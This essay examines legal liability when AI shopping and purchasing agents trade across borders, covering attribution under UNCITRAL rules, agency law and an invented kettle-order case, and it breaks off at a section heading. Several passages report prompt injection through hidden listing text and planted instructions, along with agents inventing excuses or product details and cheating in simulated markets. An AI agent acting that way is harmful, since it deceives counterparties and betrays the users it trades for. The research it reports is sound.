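# Who bears the loss when AI agents trade with each other across borders

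## The parties to a deal between agents, and a worked case

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making an offer or a payment, without a person approving each one. Companies and consumers now use agents to buy and sell. The person or company an agent deals for is its user. The person or company on the other side is the counterparty, who may also use an agent and may be in another country. A deal can go wrong through an ordinary mistake, such as an agent ordering too many of something. Contract law, payment rules and claims against the companies that make the agents all affect who bears the loss, and each is more complicated when the parties are in different countries.

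A purchase by an agent has up to four steps. The agent searches, which means reading listings and comparing them with its instructions. It may negotiate, usually by exchanging messages in ordinary language. It accepts an offer, which is normally the moment a contract comes into being. Then it pays. Today's shopping agents get through the last two steps by one of two routes. Some drive the shop's own web pages, filling in forms and pressing buttons as a shopper would. Others use a commerce protocol, a shared message format through which the shop hands the agent its checkout. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of the agent orders in Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) went through ordinary store pages and 20% through a protocol. (Forter screens online orders for fraud; BFCM is the sales weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday.)

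The user's instructions are a weak point. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an agent to writing a contract. Nobody can write down in advance what they would want in every situation, so the agent fills the gaps and may choose differently than its user would have.

In an ordinary web shop, a person deals with a fixed program. The seller sets the price and unit of sale beforehand, and the buyer can read a summary before ordering. The law firm Linklaters uses the term agent-to-site for trade in which an agent replaces the shopper but the shop is unchanged. In agent-to-agent trade, there is software on both sides. The agents set the terms by exchanging messages, and no person may read those terms until the goods arrive. This is awkward for the law because many rules about mistakes depend on what each side knew or meant when it agreed, and neither user had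 thought about this particular contract.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small real market of this kind. In December 2025, Anthropic had its model, Claude, interview 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, then turned each person's answers into instructions for an agent. The agents posted listings in an office chat channel, haggled and closed deals without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In parallel test runs, a weaker model sold a broken folding bike for $38, and a stronger model sold it to the same buyer for $65. People with the weaker model got worse deals and did not seem to notice. Anthropic says it does not think agents should run this way in the real world.

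### Who is involved

The main parties are the two users, a buyer and a seller. Each has a supplier, the company that builds the agent or runs it as a service for the user. The model developer, which makes the AI model inside the agent, is sometimes a separate company and sometimes the supplier itself, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT or Meta and its agent Muse. A marketplace may host the listings and decide their order. A payment provider, such as a card network or a processor like Stripe, moves the money.

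Normally, only the two users are parties to the sale. Separate contracts connect the others. For example, the buyer has terms of service with its own supplier, and that supplier has a licence from the model developer. The buyer usually has no contract with the company that supplied the seller's agent.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman identifies five parties who might bear the loss. The user may have been unclear, or the agent's provider may have built a model that misunderstood a clear request. The airline gained from the counteroffer, a platform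 chose the order of the options, and a payment provider carried out the payments. Wagman goes a little too far in saying that no rule decides among them today, because contract law supplies a starting point. The loss stays with whoever the contract binds until another rule shifts it, and it is hard to know when one does.

### How far the trade has got

Consumers still buy little through AI agents. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. That is about one dollar for every 2,000 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same weekend a year earlier.

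Agent orders are growing fast, though from almost nothing. Forter reported that agent orders on its network in the five days to 30 November were 197 times their 2025 peak-season level. Over half of the last week's agent orders came from Muse, which Meta had introduced only in September. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, and only 4% of agent orders exceeded $1,000.

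Other holiday figures do not show agents buying things. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% in a year, but this traffic consists of people who click through from an AI assistant, and most of them do their own buying. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and that only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

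OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to some US subscribers on 13 November 2026, still requires a person to approve each purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how it works. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan, which leaves a record of what the agent had permission to buy. The card network then issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the user's check on every purchase as a first among wallets.

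With Wallet, an agent searches and fills the basket, but a person still makes the purchase. OpenAI expects users to eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and leave the rest to the agent. Wagman thinks the approval step will not last and should not, because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". But there is a legal reason to keep it for a while longer. Under an act that 49 US states have adopted, individuals may be able to undo a purchase by an electronic agent if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* links the confirmation prompts in many shopping agents to that rule. Meanwhile, United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

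Business purchasing has moved faster. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale to settle binding terms with their suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). An unwanted order between companies can be far larger than a $218 shopping basket, and business buyers often lack consumer protections.

### The kettle case

The following case is invented, and it is a business purchase of that kind.

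A retailer in Hamburg tells its agent, supplied by a company in California, to buy 500 kettles at no more than €40 each. A wholesaler in Singapore sells through its own agent, which offers kettles at €380 for a carton of ten. The buying agent converts the price to €38 a kettle, which is under the limit, but doesn't convert the quantity and orders 500 cartons instead of 50.

| | What the retailer wanted | What its agent ordered |
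|---|---|---|
| Cartons | 50 | 500 |
| Kettles | 500 | 5,000 |
| Price per kettle | €38 | €38 |
| Total price | €19,000 | €190,000 |

The retailer now has 4,500 kettles too many, for which it owes €171,000. It can resell them at €20 each and get €90,000 back. The remaining €81,000 is the loss. (Freight, customs duty and storage would add to it, but the sum is easier to follow without them.)

The retailer's limit applied only to the price per kettle, and €38 was within it. A cap of €20,000 on the whole order (500 kettles at €40 each) would have stopped the purchase. A person asked to approve a €190,000 order would probably have stopped it too. The case assumes that neither safeguard was in place.

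Undoing the sale would also cause a loss. The wholesaler would lose its profit on 450 cartons, and it might have to pay to bring the goods back if they had already left Singapore.

There are three variants, with the same figures in each. They differ in what happened on the seller's side.

In variant A the wholesaler's agent handles the order as routine. Its log shows no sign of an error, and a wholesaler may well sell 500 cartons at a time.

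In variant B, the agent's log contains a note that the order is probably a mistake, but the agent accepts the order anyway. Whether the wholesaler then counts as having known about the mistake is a hard legal question, because its employees may never have read the note.

In Variant C, the wholesaler's listing contains text that a person would not see but the buying agent reads, and this text pushes the quantity up. Planting text that an AI system treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. According to PYMNTS, one of the high-scoring agents in an MIT study of more than 180,000 negotiations used prompt injection to get opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions.

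The retailer's position looks weakest in A and strongest in C. Even in C, it would have to show that the hidden text caused the order, and not the same carton mix-up as in the other two.

### Contract, tort and the border

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. It usually forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. In the kettle case software did both, so a court has to decide whether to treat each agent's acts as those of its user, a step called attribution. If it does, the contract binds the retailer and the wholesaler, and each must do what it promised or pay damages, which is money to make up for the other's loss. This is true even if the retailer did nothing blameworthy. The retailer's main way to escape the contract is avoidance, which means undoing a contract because of a defect in how it was formed, such as a mistake or a deception.

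A tort is a wrong for which the wrongdoer has to compensate the victim, even if the two have no contract. Deceiving someone can be a tort, and so can negligence, which is carelessness that harms somebody else.

Being bound by a contract is different from being liable. A contract binds people because they agreed to it, or because the law treats them as if they had. People are liable when they must compensate someone for a loss, typically because they committed a tort or broke a contract. The supplier in California never agreed to buy kettles, so the sale does not bind it and the wholesaler cannot make it pay the price. It may still be liable to the retailer. Linklaters names three possible grounds for claims over an agent's errors: breach of contract, negligence, and product liability, which makes producers liable for defective products. If the retailer won on one of them, it would still owe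 the wholesaler the full €190,000, but it would recover some or all of its €81,000 from the supplier.

The retailer lost €81,000 without any injury or damage to property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts in many countries are slow to award damages for it in tort, which makes the claims outside contract harder.

All of this would be difficult enough inside one country. A border adds three questions:

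1. Which country's law decides? This is the applicable law, and a claim that succeeds under one country's law may fail under another's.
2. Which forum hears the dispute? A forum is a court or an arbitral tribunal, a private panel whose decision the parties have agreed to accept. It does not always apply its own country's law. A court in Hamburg may find itself applying the law of Singapore.
3. How does the winner collect? A German judgment does not by itself let anyone seize money in a Singapore bank account. The retailer would have to go to a court there and ask it to enforce the judgment, and the cost of doing so comes out of a claim that was only worth €81,000 to begin with.

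The retailer faces these questions twice, against the wholesaler in Singapore and against the supplier in California, and could lose both times on contradictory findings. A tribunal in Singapore could hold that the contract stands and the retailer must pay. A court in California could then find that the retailer had a good ground for avoiding that contract and failed to use it, and cut its damages for that reason.

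## How deals between agents go wrong

In a bad bargain, an agent makes the kind of deal its user wanted but does the job poorly. The owner of the folding bike in Anthropic's office market wanted to sell it, but the weaker model got less for it than the stronger one did. An error is a deal the user never meant to make, such as the order for 5,000 kettles, which the Hamburg retailer didn't want at any price.

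In most countries, courts don't ask whether the price in a deal between businesses was fair, and they step in only in extreme cases, such as when one side exploits the other's desperation. If businesses could cancel deals they regretted, a buyer could keep the purchases that turned out well and cancel the rest, and sellers couldn't rely on a sale. The user has a better argument when the terms resulted from an error, since nobody on its side chose them. But the counterparty often can't see the error, and may have bought stock or turned other customers away before anyone discovers it. So courts tend to consider what the counterparty knew as well as what the user wanted.

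A rough way to tell a bad bargain from an error is to imagine showing the user the full terms a minute before the agent accepts. The deal is a bad bargain if the user would say "you could have got it cheaper", and an error if the user would say "I didn't ask for that". The test doesn't settle every case. The employee who ended up with a second identical snowboard would presumably have refused it, but his agent probably had no way to know about the first one, because the interviews behind the agents' instructions lasted under ten minutes. He got exactly the snowboard that the listing described, and most courts would leave the loss with him.

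The cause of the failure decides which legal question comes up:

| Cause | Typical case | The legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | The agent orders the wrong quantity | Can the user undo the contract for mistake? |
| Broken limit | The agent pays more than the user's cap | Does the contract bind a user whose agent went beyond its instructions? |
| Weak bargaining | The agent accepts a poor price | Usually none between buyer and seller; perhaps a claim against the supplier |
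| Invented or misunderstood terms | One agent describes goods wrongly, or the two read a price differently | What did the two sides agree? |
| Manipulation | The other side tricks the agent | Did the other side deceive the user? |
| The supplier's own interests | The agent favours a shop that pays its supplier | What does the supplier owe the user? |

### Misread instructions

Agents that misread an instruction often get most of it right. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 62 failed purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing agents. In half of them, the agent found the right kind of product but picked the wrong size, colour or quantity. In 15%, it chose the wrong product category. Quantity mistakes are more dangerous than a wrong colour, which leads to a return, because they can multiply the bill.

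Smaller models still make many mistakes with ordinary shopping lists. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 100 shopping trials each. They filled the basket exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials. Qwen3.5-35B reached the shopper's goal most often but tended to buy too much. A shopper who got everything on the list plus a few extras might not notice until the bill came. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, which would probably do better.

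One remedy is to limit when an agent can buy without confirmation. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a design in which a second, cheaper model uses the product information to judge whether a product clearly meets the shopper's main concern. If it doesn't, the shopping agent can at most ask for confirmation. This would catch an unsuitable product, but not a mistaken order for 500 cartons of a suitable one.

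### Broken limits

Some AI agents in 2025 still broke their spending limits, which ought to be the easiest instructions to follow. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in about 20,000 negotiations over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, itself included, at five budgets for each product. The budgets ran from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost, where the only correct move is to walk away. Buyers went over budget in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 2.73% with OpenAI's o3, one of the best negotiators, and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B. All of these breaches came at budgets below the retail price. Sellers sold below cost at rates from 0.31% to 7.91%.

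Newer models have nearly stopped accepting deals that lose money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a retailer bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. Both agents had instructions to refuse any deal that would lose money. When each model bargained against itself, the oldest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the flagships in none. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

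*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took part in 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated counterpart whose hidden limits the researchers knew. Seven models never broke a price limit or another hard rule, and the worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in about 2% of negotiations.

An agent that rarely breaks its limits can still agree to deals that lose money. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model that appears in all three experiments, broke the fewest budgets in Zhu and colleagues' test and no hard rules in TERMS-Bench, but it accepted loss-making contracts in 36.2% of negotiations in Liang and Xu's experiment. This is probably because comparing one price with one cap is easy, while working out whether a quantity at a total price will make money takes several steps. The agent in the kettle case made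 a similar mistake when it checked the price correctly but got the quantity wrong. GPT-4o-mini also closed only 52% of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, which gave it fewer chances to overspend.

Liang and Xu count every loss-making contract as the same failure, whether the agent miscalculated, skipped the check or ignored the rule, because the firm loses money either way. A court would have to separate these causes. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The seller sees an ordinary order from an optimistic retailer, so the deal is a bad bargain between the two of them, but it is also a breach of clear instructions between the retailer and the supplier of its agent.

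### Weak bargaining

Limits have become safer, but prices still depend on whose agent is better. Anthropic compared its models Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 using 782 agreed deals from four runs of its market, only one of which led to real exchanges. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large compared with the median price of $12. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 in one run and $35 in another. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 out of 7 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 means fair to both sides. A user who can't see that the price was bad is unlikely to complain.

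Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't help much. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have, and sellers with weaker models took in 7% to 14% less. The average deal in that comparison was worth about $1.4 million because the products included real estate, so the percentages mostly reflect house prices. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less and tended to accept the first price under their limit. A company that gives its agent a generous cap as a safety margin may therefore pay more than it needs to.

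The newest models in TERMS-Bench still win only part of the available gain, which is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini won 19% of it and the other models won 52% to 69%, although nearly all of them reached a deal almost every time one was possible. Every model did worse when the counterpart's messages contained real clues about its attitude. Friendly messages led agents to concede too much.

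Agents may also fail to shop around. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of 300 restaurants or building contractors. They ran it five times with each model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The customers' agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, so answering quickly was worth far more to a business than offering a better price. The customers' total gain also fell when searches returned 100 results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

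Those models are now a year old, and agents running on newer ones can lose money by failing to trade. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in simulated auctions. Full disclosure lowered total gains for nine of the ten, mainly because buyers offered less than sellers asked in trades that would have benefited both. Contract law cannot shift that loss because the agents never formed a contract.

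### Invented and misunderstood terms

An agent can also make false statements in a deal. In Anthropic's market, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent made up an excuse for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Nobody minded, and the outing went ahead. But if a seller's agent invented a new battery for an electric bike, the buyer could claim that the seller had misdescribed the goods. Among the eight open-weight shopping agents, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B made up product attributes much more often than the rest.

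Sometimes a deal goes wrong because the terms are unclear, even though nobody invented anything. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent with a fixed budget for three nights at a resort. It reads everything on the resort's rate page and still can't tell whether the final charge will fit the budget. If it books anyway and the bill is too high, part of the fault lies with the page. A dispute could then depend on what the resort showed the agent, which is hard to prove unless someone kept a copy of the page.

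Liang and Xu found a small version of the carton problem in four contracts, where GPT-4o-mini had entered the unit price in the field for the total payment. They corrected the figures by working out the total the agents must have meant. A court might do the same if the messages made the meaning obvious. But a total that is wrong by a factor of ten can look like a discount, and a seller with a binding order has no reason to interpret it generously.

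### Manipulation by the other side

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by putting fake credentials, invented popularity or scare stories about competitors into their descriptions, or by planting text written as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but the strongest planted instructions in the restaurant market brought the cheating business an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent it every payment. Newer and larger models resisted better, but a cheating business that can try thousands of agents doesn't need a high success rate.

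Agents can earn more by cheating, at least in simulation. *BazaarBench* (2026) had five models buy and sell in a simulated second-hand market over 45 runs. Agents earned $20 a week on average under ordinary instructions and $33 when told to act adversarially.

The law treats deception far more harshly than hard bargaining, but the line between them isn't always clear. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some sellers asked the buyer's agent for its budget early on. Many buyers' agents answered, although their instructions were to keep the figure private unless they had to reveal it. The sellers then moved their offers towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price. These buyers got a bad bargain because their agents disclosed the budget, and no court would call the sellers' question fraud.

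### The supplier's own interests

An agent may also serve someone other than its user. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents could systematically favour certain marketplaces, or that third parties could steer their choices. Such bias need not hurt the user. They describe a theoretical model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's prices down. But an agent's supplier that earns commission from shops has the opposite incentive. So might a company that runs both the agent and the marketplace, as Meta does with Muse and Facebook Marketplace.

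The experiments here show how much a supplier could influence its agents' deals without anyone noticing. They did not test a supplier that takes money to steer its agents, so they can't be used to estimate the size of that effect. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for its patience, meaning how much it should mind a delay. This number accounted for 90% of the variation their setup could explain in how the two sides split the gains. The split also varied by model. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got 70% of the gains on average with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Liang and Xu don't claim that any company intended this. Still, in a commercial product the supplier may choose both the model and the default patience, and a user who loses a few per cent on every deal would have trouble telling a biased agent from a mediocre one.

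### Losses outside the laboratory

The documented losses are small. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs that weren't on his shopping list. The agent first suggested that it had misread a line in his photo of the list, but the list had no line for eggs. According to the agent's message, Smith had checked out the basket himself. If so, he had the chance to catch the mistake and missed it, which suggests that a confirmation step may not prevent such errors. Landymore also mentions a man who said that Muse had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his home.

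PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal staff talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The loss was real, but people did the persuading, not another agent. None of these losses came from a deal between two companies' agents, let alone one across a border.

Laboratory error rates can't fill that gap. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps, cost databases and human sign-offs that companies put around purchasing agents, so real rates may be lower. But Anthropic's traders were colleagues with no wish to cheat each other, and strangers may behave worse. Bansal and colleagues made up their customers and businesses, and Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs. The experiments also generally stop when the agents agree, before anyone returns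 goods or resells them at a discount. In the kettle case, the size of the loss depends on the €20 resale price.

Some results from simulated markets may not hold up even within the simulation. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) re-examined a simulated market in which a safeguard seemed to work well. The result depended heavily on the software around the models, and giving sellers a stronger profit motive didn't reliably change their profits. In control tests with scripted sellers, the safeguard created value only when the sellers were destroying it in one particular way. With other sellers, it could just move money from one side to the other, or leave the two sides worse off in total.

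## Whose act an agent's offer is

In the kettle case, the buying agent orders 500 cartons, the selling agent accepts, and no person on either side sees the messages. The retailer will want to argue that the order was a mistake, but that argument only matters if the order was the retailer's. So a court must first decide whether software can make a contract that nobody reviewed, and whose act each message was.

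### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Companies' computers were sending each other purchase orders decades before language models existed, and lawyers worried that a court might refuse to enforce an order no person had seen. The 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts removed that worry in the states that joined it. Under article 12, a court may not reject a contract solely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did. The rule applies whether a machine deals with a person or with another machine. A court can still reject the contract on other grounds, and article 12 doesn't identify whom the contract binds.

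The convention also has few members. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, counts 20 ratifications. Singapore appears as a party in the status table that UNCITRAL (2025) keeps, but Germany and the United States don't. (UNCITRAL is the UN's commission on international trade law, which drafted the convention.)

In the US, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 lets the parties' electronic agents form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they reached. An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review, so today's AI agents fit. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which a party may prove in any manner. In their official comments, the drafters described an electronic agent as a tool and reasoned that a tool's user is generally responsible for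 its results. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if such programs arrived.

The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 still applies in New York, the only state that has not adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The E-Sign Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

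Many countries, including Germany, have no statute on whose act an AI agent's offer is, so their courts have to apply general contract law. According to Kern, most German scholars treat an AI system as its user's tool, and an order binds the buyer if it looks to the seller like the buyer's order.

Kern also goes too far in thinking that AI agents cannot make binding international sales when one side is in a country such as Chile, Russia or Vietnam, because those countries have reserved the right under the UN sales convention to insist on written contracts. Two agents that exchange messages leave a text, and under UNCITRAL's model rules a message meets a writing requirement if people can retrieve it later. The result depends on whether the country accepts electronic writing, just as it does when people send the messages. In any case, neither Germany nor Singapore has made the reservation.

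### The user as the default

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the commission adopted in July 2024, addresses the question that the convention left open. It covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, including one that may give different outputs for the same input, as language models usually do.

Article 5 keeps the convention's rule on validity and extends it to single actions, both when a contract is formed and while it is in force. For example, an insurer's automated rejection of a claim can't lose its legal effect merely because no employee looked at it.

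Article 7 is about attribution. UNCITRAL (2025), in the guide it published with the Model Law, explains the term as linking an output to a person, to the exclusion of the system itself. The article does this in two steps. Under article 7(1), any procedure the parties have agreed on comes first. Two companies might agree that every order carrying a certain digital key counts as the buyer's, whichever system sent it. They can put this in a contract between them or both accept the rules of a platform. (Terms of this kind can also share out losses, which is a subject for later.)

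The retailer and the wholesaler had no such agreement, so article 7(2) applies. It attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That sounds easy until the agent runs on somebody else's servers, as the Hamburg retailer's does. The retailer typed the instruction, but the company in California built the agent and keeps it running. UNCITRAL's test is which person has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in all the circumstances. Its guide lists five factors that may be relevant:

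| Factor | In the kettle case |
|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | The retailer, to buy kettles |
| Who controlled its operating parameters and the action | Both: the retailer set the quantity and price limit, the supplier decided how the agent works |
| Who gained from the action | The retailer gets the goods; the supplier at most gets a fee |
| The nature and purpose of the contract | Buying stock for resale is a retailer's business |
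| Trade usages and the parties' past practice | None, if this is their first deal |

Control is the only factor that points towards California, and it does so only partly, so the order is the retailer's. This is true even if the retailer did not know about each step its agent took. Under the same test, the acceptance is the wholesaler's act, so the wholesaler would also be bound if its agent had priced the kettles too low.

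The supplier would have a stronger link if it bought the kettles in its own name and resold them to the retailer. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, note that some payment companies already act as "merchant of record" and take on some of the liability for goods that others make or supply. An agent's supplier could do the same for its users.

Article 7(2) doesn't help much when it's unclear who was instructing the agent. Suppose a thief takes over the retailer's account and uses its agent to order kettles. The thief is arguably the person using the system for that purpose, and according to UNCITRAL's guide, the article doesn't cover identity checks. A wholesaler that wants protection against this needs an agreed procedure under article 7(1), or some other way to check who is behind the agent.

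Under article 7(3), a court may not deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, so the retailer loses the argument it would most like to make. The unexpected outcome can still matter later, under rules on mistake or under the Model Law's optional article 8, which sometimes stops the other side from relying on an unexpected action. Article 7(4) also leaves open the legal consequences of attributing an action to someone, including who is liable.

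No state appears to have enacted the Model Law by the autumn of 2025. The overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2025) issued on 22 September of that year has no column for it. This is slow but not unusual for a text adopted in 2024. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce has shaped legislation in 88 states, by UNCITRAL's count. In May 2026, UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) proposed putting the attribution rule into a single text combining the commission's work on electronic commerce, and suggested that the rule might apply outside contracts too. In July 2026 the commission decided on further work that includes automated contracting. For now, a judge can read article 7 as a careful statement of what many legal systems already do, but can apply it as law only if the judge's own state or the state whose law governs the contract has enacted it.

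### Why not agency law?

Agency law may lead to the same result. It covers people who make deals for others, such as brokers and purchasing managers. The person they act for is the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words or conduct. It has apparent authority when something the principal has done leads the other side to reasonably believe the agent may make the deal. Either kind binds the principal. If the agent had neither, the principal can usually refuse the deal, unless it later approves (ratifies) it.

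Stern and Greenwood illustrate this with the manager of a whiskey bar. Being in charge of the menu gives her implied authority to buy supplies for mocktails. Their example of apparent authority is her telling a distributor that she may buy new products for the bar. This example is incomplete, because an agent can't create its own authority by announcing it. The bar must also have done something, such as giving her the job. Likewise, if a software buying agent writes "I am authorised to spend €200,000", the message alone doesn't prove that its user allowed this.

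The two accounts differ when an agent exceeds its limits. The retailer never gave its agent actual authority to buy 5,000 kettles, so under agency law the wholesaler would have to prove apparent authority, perhaps by showing that the retailer had connected the agent to its trading account or paid for earlier orders. The wholesaler would often succeed, but it might not on a first order from an unknown buyer, and it would then bear the loss from an instruction it had no way of seeing. Plain attribution puts that risk on the retailer, who wrote the instruction and could have added a cap on the whole order.

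If the agent were human, in many legal systems the wholesaler could hold it personally liable for making a deal without authority, on the reasoning that it implicitly promised it had that authority. Software has no assets to pay with. It also has no will or beliefs that the law recognises, so a court applying the rule on actual authority would have to ask what a language model "reasonably believed" about the number 500. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), which US courts often consult, a computer program can't be a legal agent. It is an instrument of the person using it, who faces the same consequences if it malfunctions as with any other instrument. UNCITRAL's guide likewise calls automated systems tools with no independent will or legal personality.

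In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket to travel after a death in the family and claim the reduced fare afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay him the reduction. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. This is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, so the tribunal had to decide whether the chatbot's words were the airline's, but not whether a chatbot can make a contract.

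In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, took a similar view of users when it set aside an injunction Amazon had obtained against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the court held, on the record before it, that the user directing the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal computer-misuse statute.

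A legislature could give agents a legal status of their own. Kern reads a 2023 United Arab Emirates statute as granting legal capacity to trading technologies, but even there the business owner remains accountable for what they do. Someone could also form and fund a company around an agent, an option better discussed with registers.

Agency law is still useful when applied to the company that runs the software. Stern and Greenwood argue that this company may be its customer's legal agent, depending on factors such as the terms of service and how the customer set the agent up. If so, it would owe the customer loyalty, including a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. Some terms of service already describe the relationship this way. The Model Law leaves room for this because article 7 doesn't displace agency law. A court could attribute the kettle order to the California company and then treat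 the company as having acted for the retailer. The retailer would normally still owe the price, but if the company had exceeded its authority, the wholesaler would at least have a claim against a party that, unlike the software, can hold money.

### Can a vague instruction be consent?

Attributing the agent's order to the retailer can look like a fiction, because contracts rest on agreement and the retailer agreed to very little. It didn't choose the wholesaler, the carton size or when to buy. With older ordering software, a buyer could say that every order followed from a rule it had approved, such as reordering when stock fell below 50. A language model fills in whatever the instruction leaves out, and might fill it in differently on another day. On this view, an order for 5,000 kettles is no more the retailer's decision than an order placed by a stranger would be.

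According to Kern, the usual German reply is that users show a general intention to act and to conclude contracts by putting the system into operation, and that this intention covers what the system then does. The drafters of the US act similarly found the necessary intention in the programming and use of the machine. In ordinary life, people also bind themselves to details they haven't seen. For example, someone who signs a blank order form and hands it to an assistant to fill in will usually have to honour what the assistant writes.

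The reply is logically incomplete, because a general intention to buy kettles explains why some order binds the retailer but not why this one does. The rest of the case for attribution is about reliance and risk. The wholesaler sees only a message, and contract law in most countries gives weight to how a message reasonably looks to the recipient. In 1984 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this to a savings bank whose letter read like a new guarantee, although the bank said it had only meant to report one it believed already existed. The court held that the letter could bind the bank if, with proper care, the bank could have realised how it would be understood, but left the bank the possibility of avoiding the declaration for mistake. The kettle order fits that pattern well. It counts as the retailer's order, and the retailer's lack of intention to place it is a reason to ask whether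 the retailer can undo it.

Attribution is harder to defend when the user never meant to buy anything. Suppose the retailer had only asked its agent to compare prices, and the agent placed an order. The wording of article 7(2) leaves open whether the retailer used the system "for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide doesn't require the user to know of each operation, and a retailer that had stored its payment details in the agent had clearly given it the means to buy. But if the supplier had sold the agent as a search tool, a court could reasonably say that the retailer was using it only to search.

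### Consumers

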